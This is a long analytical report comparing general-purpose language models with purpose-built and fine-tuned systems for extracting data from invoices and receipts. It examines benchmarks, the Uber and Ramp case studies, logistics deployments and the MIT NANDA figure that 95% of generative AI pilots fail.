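LlamaExtract also relies on a language model. LlamaIndex's *Configuring Extract* calls it "the underlying LLM", which could mean a model LlamaIndex trained or another company's. LlamaIndex's *Tiers* says that two of the parsing tiers read pages with OCRia-1, the company's own document model. Agentic Plus then puts "more iterative effort" into the result, according to LlamaIndex's *getting started* guide.

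The product is therefore a hybrid, and customers can give it a new schema without training it. Its lead over a single call to Gemini is evidence that good software around a language model improves the results. LlamaIndex didn't test a system trained on one document type, such as Microsoft's or Google's invoice parser, so the test doesn't show whether such a system beats a general-purpose model.

### A test of very long documents that Reducto paid for

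micro1's *LongExtractionBench* uses much longer documents. The data company micro1 collected 225, mostly public statistics and financial reports, with an average of 358 pages and about 88,700 values each. The McWilliam Piping invoice has 20 values, so few accounts departments will ever receive anything similar.

Reducto commissioned the benchmark, designed the scoring and the method for drafting the answer key, and came first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the answer key, and people settled the cases where the two models' answers differed and checked a sample of the rest. micro1 discloses all this and states that Reducto did not change the set of documents. micro1 has released only 50 of the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the full test.

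Precision and recall below cover only the documents each system completed. The last column, calculated from micro1's figures, counts every uncompleted document as zero recall.

| System | Documents completed | Precision | Recall | Recall over all 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto Deep Extract | 225 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Extend | 210 | 86.4% | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 203 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 69.9% |
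| GPT-5.5 | 198 | 95.8% | 52.7% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 116 | 92.0% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Datalab | 166 | 92.8% | 33.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 95.8% | 48.6% | 24.2% |

The three general-purpose models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 109 documents. It reached its output limit on 67 of them, and 41 were too long for it to take in. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 81, including 66 where it reached its output limit, and Google's service rejected the request for another 32. (One of micro1's tables has the totals for Claude and Gemini the wrong way round.)

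GPT-5.5 never reached its output limit, but it returned only about half the rows in the documents it completed. On the 61 documents that all seven systems completed, it found 77.8% of rows and Reducto found 99.6%. A model can evidently stop before reaching its limit, as happened with the invoice reader Kumar built at Mercoa. This is more dangerous than hitting the limit, because a valid list with half its rows missing looks complete, while JSON that breaks off in the middle causes a loading error that software can detect.

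Reducto and LlamaIndex each came first in the benchmark they had a stake in, so neither result is enough to establish which service is best. LlamaExtract's Agentic tier, one step below Agentic Plus, had similar recall in the two tests, at 77.2% on LlamaIndex's long documents and 77.5% in micro1's test. General-purpose models missed many rows in both tests when used in a single call. Extend's results differed sharply between the tests, and its recall was only 51.5% on LlamaIndex's long documents.

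### Whether splitting the task removes the failures

If long answers fail, a developer can ask for less at a time by splitting the document into groups of pages or the schema into groups of fields. LlamaIndex has advised customers to do this and merge the results when an answer exceeded the language model's output limit. Contextual AI's researchers left this approach for future work, so their study doesn't show whether ten requests for about 37 fields each would have succeeded on the financial filings.

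Splitting does make failures easier to repair. Suppose each of ten requests has a 95% chance of returning valid JSON, and failures are independent. The chance that all ten succeed on the first attempt is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the software retries each failed request once, each request's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 97.5%.

Retrying works here because software can detect broken JSON. It can't detect a missing row unless the document gives a total or row count to check against. Shorter page ranges should reduce omissions, since the model has fewer rows to copy each time.

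Splitting the schema also means the model has to read the document again for each request. One 48-page Nike filing in Contextual AI's benchmark takes 111,168 input tokens, so ten requests would take 1.1 million. Caching makes this less expensive, since cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate in the model prices Zhang and colleagues list. Smaller requests don't guarantee better accuracy either, as tests of one-field-at-a-time prompts on Spanish electricity bills showed.

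Coding agents can also avoid the output limit by writing a program that copies thousands of rows into a file, so the model doesn't have to write each one. LlamaIndex's prompt encouraged them to do this for large, regular tables. GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% overall in a single call and 93.6% in Codex. Claude Opus scored 30.1% in a single call and 87.1% in Claude Code. Its very low single-call score is probably due more to Anthropic's service rejecting schemas than to poor reading.

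Even so, agents omit rows. Codex had a precision of 94.0% on long documents but a recall of 78.6%. It also did worse on rotated pages and pages without a text layer, where its F1 was 81.0%. On one degraded list of law firms and their clients, it ran words together and garbled the email addresses.

Newer models still have this problem. In LlamaIndex's later ExtractBench Pro, even the two best agents made errors on about four in ten of the difficult documents. That test used different documents, so it doesn't show how much the newer models would improve on the July scores.

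### Consistency across repeated runs

A single test run doesn't show whether a system would give the same answers if run again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in 18 models, though not on business documents. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times.

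If a model is right *c* times out of *n*, the chance that *k* answers drawn from those *n* are all right is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. Its chance of being right on all of four tries is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

The strictest score multiplies this chance across the four questions in a group, so it requires 16 right answers. These are the results for the top five models, in percent:

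| Model | Single try | Same question, four tries | Four related questions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.8 |

Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring right answers to four different questions, rather than from unreliability between runs. Repetition alone lowers the average by only 1.4 points.

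A company that runs each invoice twice and compares the results to catch errors would miss nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The model gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time, and it was wrong on all four tries 2.1% of the time. The comparison would catch more of the errors made by less consistent models. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strictest score to questions a model never got right, and half to questions it got right only sometimes.

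A second model from another company is probably a better check, but it wouldn't be fully independent, because when several models failed within a group, they tended to fail on the same question.

The scores don't apply directly to invoices. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday work. People working alone answered 90.8% of the main questions correctly, fewer than the best models did.

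A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The largest groups were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, which have little to do with copying a total. But reading text in images was also among the models' weaker skills. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its strictest score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. Extra reasoning may therefore help a model work out a due date from the payment terms, but it will probably help little with misread digits.

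## Uber and Ramp, two firms that tried both approaches

Uber and Ramp have both used models they trained themselves and general-purpose models to read financial documents. Uber fine-tuned several open models on its invoices but then chose GPT-4. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and software for expenses and bill payments, used GPT models to read receipts before it fine-tuned open models for the same task. Nearly all the published figures come from the two firms or their suppliers. The documents are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

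### Uber's old process and TextSense

Uber's suppliers either look up their purchase order on Uber's supplier website and submit an invoice against it, or email a PDF. Under the old process, software bots entered the details of some emailed invoices, and a person briefly checked the result. Clerks entered the rest by hand. Uber doesn't say how many invoices were in each group, but says a substantial portion of invoices needed manual work. The bots also performed worse at high volumes.

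Uber's engineers described the replacement in April 2025. It runs on TextSense, a platform that other Uber teams can use for other kinds of document. TextSense first improves poor scans and converts PDFs, Word files and images to a standard format. After OCR, a language model extracts the fields for the checks and review described earlier. TextSense also takes key details from the supplier's email.

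Teams can add a new kind of document mostly by changing settings. Uber says the system adapts to new formats without hand-written rules, but its engineers also describe configuring templates for individual countries, so some setup work remains.

### Flan-T5 against GPT-4

To choose a model, Uber's engineers used 90% of the past year's invoices for training and 10% for testing. Each example paired the text of a PDF with the record Uber had already entered for that invoice in its ordinary accounting work, which served as the correct answer. A small group of suppliers sends many of the invoices, and the engineers also labelled documents from high-volume suppliers whose fields the model often got wrong.

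They fine-tuned several open language models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Flan-T5. Flan-T5 got more than 90% of header fields right and did well on the first line item of each invoice, but its accuracy dropped considerably from the second line item on. It also output values that weren't on the invoice, especially in the line items. On the piping invoice, a model with this weakness might read the couplers correctly and then make up a price for the PVC pipes.

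GPT-4 without fine-tuning was slightly less accurate on header fields but better on line items. Uber judged it more accurate overall and chose it.

Uber doesn't explain why Flan-T5 failed after the first line. Length may have been a problem, since later rows appear further into both the page and the answer. The training records may also have been inconsistent. If some clerks had entered a bill like McWilliam Piping's as a single line for $1,419.57 and others as all three rows, the model would have had contradictory examples of what to do after the first row.

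Uber's data split probably helped Flan-T5. Uber doesn't mention keeping any suppliers out of the training data, and since a few suppliers send so many of the invoices, most test invoices probably came from suppliers the model had trained on. GPT-4 still did better on line items. Because of the split, the test is also weak evidence of how either model would handle a new supplier's layout.

The result also depends on the models Uber compared. Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and is almost certainly far smaller than GPT-4. In the Zhejiang receipt test described earlier, a fine-tuned Qwen model did better than GPT-5 on line items, so fine-tuned models aren't always worse at them.

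### Why Uber moved its business rules into a separate step

The records used to fine-tune the open models already reflected some of Uber's business rules, so the models learned those rules along with the reading task. GPT-4 had not been trained on the records, and Uber found it poor at reproducing their patterns but very good at returning what was in the document.

Suppose a company always pays 60 days after the invoice date, whatever due date the supplier prints. Its past records contain the calculated date, so a model fine-tuned on them learns to return that date. GPT-4 reads the invoice correctly and returns the printed date, but this counts as an error if the company scores both models against its records. Differences like this may explain some of Flan-T5's small lead on header fields.

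Uber closes this gap with ordinary code. GPT-4 extracts everything Uber needs from the invoice, and a post-processing layer applies the business logic before a person sees the record. In the example, the code would add 60 days to the invoice date. If the company changed its terms to 45 days, a programmer could change one number, whereas the fine-tuned model would keep returning dates based on the old terms until the company had collected enough new records and retrained it.

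The separation also makes invented values easier to catch. When a fine-tuned model returns a date that isn't on the page, it may have applied a rule correctly or made the date up, and searching the page won't show which. If the model is only supposed to copy, a value missing from the page is suspicious, and the word-for-word check described earlier can flag it.

The disadvantage is that someone has to know the rules and write them down. A fine-tuned model can learn habits that clerks follow but have never written down, such as always charging one supplier's bills to a particular office. A company that switches to GPT-4 may discover such habits only when reviewers keep making the same correction.

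### Uber's results

Uber reports an overall accuracy of 90%. It adds that 35% of submitted invoices reached a near-perfect 99.5%, and that "65% achieved more than 80% accuracy". The last figure can mean two things:

| Meaning of "65%" | About 99.5% accurate | 80% to 99.5% | 80% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices above 80%, including the best 35% | 35% of invoices | 30% | 35% |
| The invoices outside the best 35% | 35% of invoices | 65% | None |

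The second reading fits the overall figure more easily. If every invoice counts equally and the best 35% average 99.5%, the other 65% must average about 85% for the overall average to be 90%. The first reading is also possible, but it requires fairly high scores throughout. If the middle group averaged 95%, the worst group would have to average about 76%. The difference matters to a company planning its staffing because a clerk may find it quicker to retype an invoice with many errors than to correct it.

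On either reading, about two-thirds of invoices probably needed at least one correction, because one wrong value among 20 lowers an invoice's score to 95%, well below 99.5%. Some lower scores may come from descriptions that matched only approximately, though, and needed no correction.

Uber says that manual invoicing fell by half, but people still reviewed every record, so the figure must refer to typing in invoices, not checking them. Uber hopes to process invoices without review later, but only where accuracy has been 100%.

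Average handling time fell by 70%, partly because of GPT-4 and partly because Uber redesigned the review screen. The new screen puts warnings next to the PDF and the extracted data, so reviewers can check a record mostly by looking across the screen. Flan-T5 with the same screen would also have saved time, though reviewers would have had more line items to fix.

Costs fell by only 25–30% compared with the manual process, and Uber doesn't explain why this is so much less than the 70% cut in handling time. Handling is only part of the cost of an invoice, which also includes approvals, payment and supplier queries. If handling accounts for 40% of the cost, cutting it by 70% saves 28% of the total. Uber also has to pay for OCR, GPT-4 and the engineers who maintain TextSense. The handling-time figure could also cover only invoices that go through the new system, while the cost figure covers all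 of them.

The saving is relative to manual work, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 costs less to run than the fine-tuned Flan-T5, which was probably cheaper per invoice. A company that already uses an invoice parser from Google or Microsoft has less typing to eliminate and should expect a smaller saving.

### Ramp's early systems

Ramp's history is less clear-cut than Uber's because it has often used several systems at once for different jobs. It first paid the data company Scale to process receipts. Ian Macomber, who leads Ramp's data team, recalls in Credal's *Ramp's Ian Macomber on Building Model-Agnostic Systems* (2025) that this cost "something like 10 cents an invoice". A GPT model then did the work better and more cheaply. Macomber says later models came close to 100% accuracy on the task, after which they differed only in price.

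The task was receipt matching, in which software pairs an uploaded receipt with a card payment. This is probably easier than extracting a full invoice, because the amount, date and merchant's name are usually enough to find the payment. Macomber gives no measured accuracy, so the 100% is best taken as a rough impression.

Ramp also had an in-house model, but it identified merchants from card transactions and didn't read receipts. A card record might name the payment company Square when the customer had bought coffee from Blue Bottle. In *Geoff Charles, VP of Product at Ramp, on Ramp's AI flywheel*, Asplund's GPT-4-era interview for the research firm Sacra, Charles calls the language model that replaced the in-house one "exponentially better". He gives no figures, but the task suits a general-purpose model, whose pretraining data covers many thousands of businesses.

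Charles also told Asplund that a general model could match the accuracy of specialised invoice-reading vendors, within a margin of error, at a fraction of the cost. It could answer new questions as well. OCR vendors had never needed data on minibar charges, so to detect them on hotel bills, Ramp would once have had to build a classifier for every type of liquor. With GPT-4, it could ask whether a bill included a minibar charge.

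In the 2023 report *Ramp's LLM workflow*, Asplund compares 6 cents for a human annotation through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with 0.2 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asplund calls this a 20-fold reduction, but it is 30-fold. The lower price also matches OpenAI's price for 1,000 tokens at the time. An invoice page with 2,340 tokens, the average in the AWS test, would have cost about half a cent, not counting output.

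Ramp kept using specialised tools when it adopted GPT-4. At the time of Charles's interview, it typically used LayoutLM with Microsoft's Form Recognizer (later renamed Document Intelligence) to work out the rows and columns on a page. GPT-4 or Claude then filled in the fields. Jsonformer, a project by Ramp's head of applied AI, kept the output in the required structure.

Even then, Ramp was running some fine-tuned models of its own. Charles described GPT-4 as high-quality but very slow and expensive, and Claude as somewhere in between. The local models were fast and cheap and worked well on simple tasks such as classifying transactions. Ramp had also distilled other companies' models into small ones that each did a single task.

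### Why Ramp went back to training

By March 2024, Ramp was fine-tuning open models to turn the OCR text of receipts into JSON, according to Modal's *How Ramp automated receipt processing with fine-tuned LLMs* (2024). Modal sells the computing service Ramp used to train and run the models, so it had a commercial interest in the story.

According to Modal, Ramp tried OpenAI and similar providers but couldn't customise their models enough, and it worried about cost, reliability and security. It then considered companies that fine-tune open models for their customers, but these didn't give it enough control either. On Modal, Ramp's engineers could write their own preparation steps, train hundreds of candidate models in parallel and compare the results.

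Modal reports that the number of receipts needing manual work fell by 34%. If 15 of every 100 receipts had needed it before, about 10 would need it afterwards. Modal doesn't give the starting rate or name the earlier system, so the new models could have been more accurate than GPT models, or they could have replaced something weaker.

The figure is hard to reconcile with Macomber's account, because if GPT models had already reached nearly 100%, fine-tuning would have had few errors left to remove. The two accounts may describe different tasks, since a model can match a receipt to the right card payment and still get the tax amount wrong. They may also describe different years, since Macomber spoke ten months after Modal published its account.

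Modal estimates that the infrastructure costs 79% less than major providers such as OpenAI, which would cut a bill of $10,000 a month to $2,100. The estimate covers only infrastructure, so it probably leaves out the cost of engineers who prepare data, train the models and replace them when better ones appear. That cost hardly depends on the number of receipts, so fine-tuning suits a company that processes a very large number.

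In another of Modal's examples, a Ramp engineer used a language model to strip personal information from 25,000 invoices. The job would have taken three days on one machine, but it took 20 minutes on 256 cloud workers and cost $100, or 0.4 cents per invoice. Removing names and addresses is a different task from extracting fields, but the example gives an idea of how low computing costs already were.

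Privacy limits what Ramp's shared models can learn. Ramp says it trains them on aggregated and masked customer data, so they learn how documents are structured rather than what a particular customer's documents contain. It supplies private data only in the prompt and doesn't store it in the model. A shared model can therefore learn where receipts usually show the tax, but not that one customer books all of McWilliam Piping's bills to a maintenance account.

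### Learning each customer's habits

Ramp's newer invoice software gets this kind of knowledge from a customer's past bills. Its Smart OCR identifies the supplier on an invoice, looks up earlier invoices from that supplier and applies any instructions the customer has saved. Reading a bill typically takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to Ramp's support page. Unlike Uber's system, Smart OCR reads only the file marked as the invoice, so it would miss a cost split that the supplier had explained in the covering email.

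In April 2026, Ramp's *Fix an invoice once and AP agent remembers forever* announced that its accounts payable (AP) agent now compares the raw scan of each invoice with the bill the customer finally approved and stores the differences as rules for later invoices. If a customer used to pay a supplier after 20 days and recently began paying on receipt, the agent follows the recent practice. Customers can also write instructions in plain English, for example to combine 15 line items into totals for software and goods while keeping tax separate. For each value, the agent cites the past bill or instruction it relied on.

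Ramp says it now processes twice as many invoices without manual work as before. This comes from internal data, and Ramp doesn't say what share of its invoices need no manual work. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 40% to 80% would both be a doubling, but in the first case people would still have to do some work by hand on four out of five invoices. An earlier version of the agent, launched in October 2025, filled in 85% of accounting fields correctly at the first attempt, also according to Ramp.

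### Ramp's 2026 benchmark

Ramp also tests general-purpose models on its own data. ZenML's *Comprehensive LLM Benchmarking for Financial Automation Tasks* (2026) summarises Ramp's benchmark of more than 13 models on six tasks. Most of the models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a few are open. ZenML, a software company that collects such case studies, describes the rankings but gives few of the scores.

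Ramp measured the perfect extraction rate for invoices, taking the bill that each customer finally submitted as the right answer. Some invoices run to hundreds of pages, and some answers don't appear on the invoice. For instance, a customer may form invoice numbers by writing "INV" followed by the invoice date, and the model has to recognise this pattern from earlier bills.

Gemini 3 Flash came close to GPT-5.1 on high reasoning at less than a third of the cost. Almost every model did better with more time to reason. Common mistakes involved ambiguous dates and fields the model derived incorrectly from other fields, and more reasoning could plausibly help with both.

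The measure suits a company that wants to reduce clerical work, but it depends on customers noticing mistakes. If Ramp's software filled in a wrong due date and the customer approved the bill without looking, the benchmark would treat that date as correct. It would then credit a model that repeated the mistake and fail one that read the invoice correctly. This would favour models that behave like the one Ramp was using when the bills arrived.

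In a talk summarised in ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), Ramp says it first treated users' approvals of employee expenses as correct. It then found that some users didn't know the policy, trusted their colleagues without checking or made careless decisions, particularly at weekends. Ramp began weekly sessions in which engineers, designers and other staff labelled expenses together. ZenML doesn't describe similar sessions for invoices.

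The second test used over 500 real profit-and-loss statements, from which Ramp extracts revenue, net income and other figures before offering credit to a customer. Some figures, such as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), have to be calculated. ZenML reports that Ramp counted a value as correct if it was within 1% of its risk staff's answer, and also tried limits of 5% and 10%.

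Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the 1% limit for about a quarter of the cost. At the 10% limit, it beat every Claude model. Claude models made fewer small errors than Gemini models but more large ones. A lender may care more about the large errors, since a revenue figure that is 2% too high will rarely change a credit decision. An accounts department can't accept either kind. On the piping invoice, even the 1% limit would let through a $15 mistake in the total.

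In a test of whether an employee's expense complied with company policy, the models differed most clearly in how they handled uncertainty. A model could approve the expense, reject it or answer that it was unsure. GPT-5.1 was often confident and wrong, while GPT-5.4 was accurate but more often unsure. Ramp tracked how often a model's decision differed from the human reviewer's and how often the model sent an expense to a person. A cautious model differs from the reviewer less often but sends more expenses to people, so the better choice depends on how many expenses a company's staff can check.

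This result is about expense policies, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would leave more invoice fields blank than GPT-5.1. But the electricity-bill study found a similar contrast between Mistral-small and Gemini.

In another of Ramp's tests, models assigned expenses to accounting categories. Every model was substantially more accurate when Ramp counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's top three choices. A clerk choosing from three suggestions could therefore work faster than one searching the whole list, even if the first suggestion is often wrong. When models had to choose which of a customer's budgets to charge, extra reasoning made little difference, but access to web search improved all of them, apparently because they had lacked information about the merchants.

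Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the rankings are already dated. The benchmark also covers only general-purpose models. It doesn't include the receipt models Ramp fine-tuned in 2024 or a commercial invoice parser, so it can't show whether Ramp would do better with either.

### Why the firms chose differently

Uber needed accurate line items because it has to match each invoice to a purchase order. Ramp could do a lot with a receipt's merchant, date and total. Flan-T5's score of over 90% on header fields might have been good enough for a company with needs like Ramp's, and its failures on the second and third rows would have mattered much less.

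Ramp also had more to gain from a low price per document. It had more than 15,000 customers when Charles spoke to Asplund, and all of them could use the same receipt model, so Ramp could spread the cost of training over a very large number of receipts. Uber, by contrast, processes only its own suppliers' invoices. Reading documents is part of the product Ramp sells, so it has a stronger reason than Uber to employ people who can train and maintain models.

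The savings reported for the two firms have different baselines. Uber compared GPT-4 and its surrounding software with manual work, while Modal compared Ramp's fine-tuned models with providers like OpenAI. Both results can be right, because a general-purpose model can cost less than a clerk, and a fine-tuned model can cost less still if there are enough documents.

The choice of approach also depends on how many companies' rules a system must follow. Uber's engineers can write one company's rules in code, even if those rules vary by country. Ramp now has more than 70,000 customers, each with its own accounts and payment habits, and it could hardly write code for all of them. It would also be difficult to train a separate model for a small customer with only a few dozen past bills. Ramp can use one model for everyone and still follow each customer's practice by supplying that customer's past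 bills and written instructions along with the invoice.

Like other forms of retrieval, this helps less with a new supplier. Neither Ramp nor Uber has published its accuracy on first invoices from new suppliers, so their experience offers little evidence that general-purpose models handle unfamiliar documents better.

Both firms kept much of their older systems when they changed models. GPT-4 at Uber and the fine-tuned receipt models at Ramp both worked from OCR text. Both firms also kept their past records, which they need to test new models even if they no longer train on them.

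Ramp can easily replace a model while leaving the rest of the system in place. Its product teams reach all models through one internal service, and ZenML reports that they can switch from a GPT model to Claude or Gemini by changing a setting. Ramp says it continually tests models on finance tasks and chooses the best one for each job based on performance and cost. PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe made an almost identical move in the same week of August.

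It isn't clear whether Ramp still uses fine-tuned models for receipts. In July 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning among its interests, so the company probably still trains models for something. Each new general-purpose model weakens the case for an older fine-tuned one, unless the fine-tuned model is much cheaper to run or Ramp retrains it.

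Neither firm let its software act alone at first. Ramp's expense agent initially only made suggestions, and customers later asked it to approve small purchases automatically, such as those under $20. Customers can now set the limits themselves. Starting with invoices is riskier, because an invoice may be for thousands of dollars and a wrong bank account number can send the whole payment to a stranger.

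## Other deployment reports and surveys of failed projects

Few companies have described their document systems in as much detail as Uber and Ramp. Most accounts are short success stories with one or two figures. Surveys cover more companies, but most are about AI in general. Words such as "failure" and "accuracy" are used loosely in both company accounts and surveys, so readers have to work out what each figure measures.

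### Wrong values, manual handling and abandoned projects

"Failure" can mean that the software records a wrong value, such as $688.40 for the copper pipes on the McWilliam Piping invoice, that it sends a document to a person, or that the company abandons the whole project.

Misread values, invoices sent to a clerk and abandoned projects can each occur without the others. When the software sends the piping invoice to a clerk because a row doesn't add up, it is working as intended. It may also read all 20 values correctly and still send the invoice to a clerk because the purchase order number is missing. A company may abandon an accurate system because it can't connect the system to its accounts.

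Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices with 20 values each, and its software reads 19,800 of the 20,000 values correctly. The software's vendor can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. The 200 wrong values fall on 150 invoices, but the software can't identify exactly which ones, so it sends 350 invoices with low confidence scores to a clerk. Another 250 go to a clerk even though the software read them correctly, because the order number is missing, the price differs from the order or nobody has confirmed delivery. Clerks therefore handle 600 of the 1,000 invoices, and the straight-through rate is 40%.

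A better model would reduce the 350 but not the 250, which depend on the suppliers and on how the company buys things.

### Three deployments in logistics

Uber Freight's *From paper to payment* describes DocAI, which the company uses to check carriers' paperwork before paying them. Bacudo's *Custom Goods Logistics nearly doubles invoice processing* (2026) reports on a warehouse company that uses software from Vroozi. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) covers UPS's response to a change in US customs rules.

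| Company | Documents and volume | What the software replaced | Reported result | Share people still handle | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Freight | Proofs of delivery; hundreds of thousands of documents a month | Human review of nearly every document | Over 99% extraction accuracy; half as many disputes | Not reported | Uber Freight |
| Custom Goods Logistics | Supplier invoices; total not reported | Typing data into the accounting system | 6–7 invoices an hour, up from 3–4 | Not reported | Vroozi and its customer |
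| UPS | Customs clearance; 112,000 packages a day | Human review | 90% cleared without manual intervention | 10% | UPS's chief executive |

Only one of the three, Uber Freight, clearly uses general-purpose models. It runs several together, including Gemini and GPT models. Vroozi's "automated data capture" could be a general-purpose model or an older invoice parser.

Uber Freight's 99% figure is for an easier task than reading a new supplier's invoice. The company already holds data on each shipment, so DocAI can compare an extracted order number or delivery date with the expected value. An accounts department can do this only when it has a matching purchase order. Uber Freight hopes to approve most documents automatically but doesn't say how many it approves that way now.

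It does say that the system frees 2,500 hours of staff time, but not over what period. If DocAI processes 200,000 documents a month and the saving is monthly, it saves 45 seconds per document, a plausible time for a quick check. If the saving is annual, it saves less than four seconds per document, and people probably still check many of the documents.

At Custom Goods Logistics, four people now do the purchasing and accounts payable work that once took eight, and the company reports annual savings in the six figures. If its figures for invoices processed per hour are per person, each invoice used to take 15 to 20 minutes of human work and now takes nine or ten. That is a large improvement but still far from full automation. The company also moved 36 warehouses onto one purchasing system with common approval rules, and the new software automatically passes approved invoices to the accounting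 system. These changes would have saved time even if clerks still typed in every invoice.

### UPS's 90% and the packages that got stuck

UPS's figures show why automation rates should be reported with total volumes. In March 2025, the company cleared 21% of 13,000 packages a day without manual intervention, leaving about 10,300 for people to handle. In September, it cleared 90% of 112,000 a day, leaving 11,200, about 9% more than in March. At March's automation rate, September's volume would have left about 88,500 packages a day, so the new system probably prevented a much larger backlog.

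The mix of packages had also changed. On August 29, 2025, the US ended an exemption that had let shipments worth $800 or less enter duty-free, and many of the extra packages were probably such shipments. If they were easier to clear than the packages UPS handled in March, the change in mix would explain part of the rise to 90%. But UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said complexity had increased along with volume, which would make the result more impressive.

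The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper, described packages stuck at a major UPS hub and quoted Tomé as saying that the last 10% "needed some help". Fox Business' *UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues* attributes the delays to the new import rules, which require detailed descriptions of goods. The backlog is therefore not evidence that UPS's AI misread documents, because even an AI that reads perfectly can't supply a description that the sender left out.

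Even a small failure rate matters at high volume. In PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), an executive at a payment software company warns of 100 problems a day, which implies about 10,000 daily transactions. At UPS's September volume, a 1% error rate would affect 1,120 packages a day.

UPS has since reported that 97% of packages clear customs on the first day, according to The Next Web's *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network*. A person may have helped with some of them, so the rise from 90% to 97% doesn't measure progress in automation.

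### Box's test and two public bodies

*Gemini 3 Flash sets a new standard for accuracy*, published by the file-storage company Box, describes a test rather than a deployment. Box compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 1,000 fields from its most difficult documents. The newer model scored 10 percentage points higher overall, 13 points higher on documents with many fields to extract, and six points higher on long documents.

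Box doesn't give either model's accuracy. A 10-point gain could mean a rise from 60% to 70%, with 300 of 1,000 fields still wrong, or from 85% to 95%, with 50 wrong. A company could let many documents through without review at 95% accuracy, but hardly any at 70%. Box offers the model in its own extraction product and didn't compare it with a purpose-built system.

Public bodies also use general-purpose models on documents, but the examples are hard to compare with invoice processing. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection records. The inspectors need help finding evidence, whereas invoice processing involves filling a fixed set of database fields.

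Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS, the US tax agency, has hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them. The number of uses does not measure how accurately the AI reads tax forms, and the missing risk assessments are a reason not to treat adoption by a public body as proof of quality.

### Where the 95% failure figure comes from

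The best-known figure on failed AI projects comes from a report by MIT's NANDA project, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) gave the figure as the share of companies' pilots that are failing. Investors took it as a judgement on AI as a whole, which Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) argues is a misreading.

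Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They give these percentages of organisations that reached each stage. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
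|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Generative AI tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

If the percentages in each row have the same base, one in four pilots of task-specific tools succeeded. That 75% failure rate is still high, but it is lower than 95%, because the 95% of organisations without a successful pilot include the 80% that never ran one.

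The 5% may also come from a very small sample. The researchers say the figures are based on individual interviews, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. If three organisations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 16%. The uncertainty is greater here because the sample wasn't random.

The report uses two definitions of success. Where it gives the percentages, a tool succeeds if users or executives say it has had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators. An invoice reader that saves each clerk an hour a day would meet the first definition even if nobody had set a target for it, while one that met a modest target without anyone noticing a benefit would meet only the second.

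The study may understate large companies' returns. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, but found that large companies took nine months or more to go from pilot to full implementation. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems.

*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) criticises the data and dismisses the report as clickbait. NANDA's researchers also have a stake in one of their conclusions, because they blame the failures mainly on tools that don't remember feedback and list NANDA's own technology for connecting AI agents among the remedies. Their complaint is plausible, since clerks would soon tire of correcting the same supplier's code every month. But interviews from early 2025 are weak evidence about products in late 2026, some of which, like Ramp's, now learn from corrections.

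The task-specific tools compared with ChatGPT were also generative AI, and many probably ran on the same models, so the comparison doesn't settle the choice between general-purpose models and purpose-built systems either. One lawyer preferred ChatGPT for drafting over a contract-analysis tool her firm had spent $50,000 on, even though the vendor said its tool used the same technology. For sensitive contracts, she wanted a system that remembered her clients' preferences.

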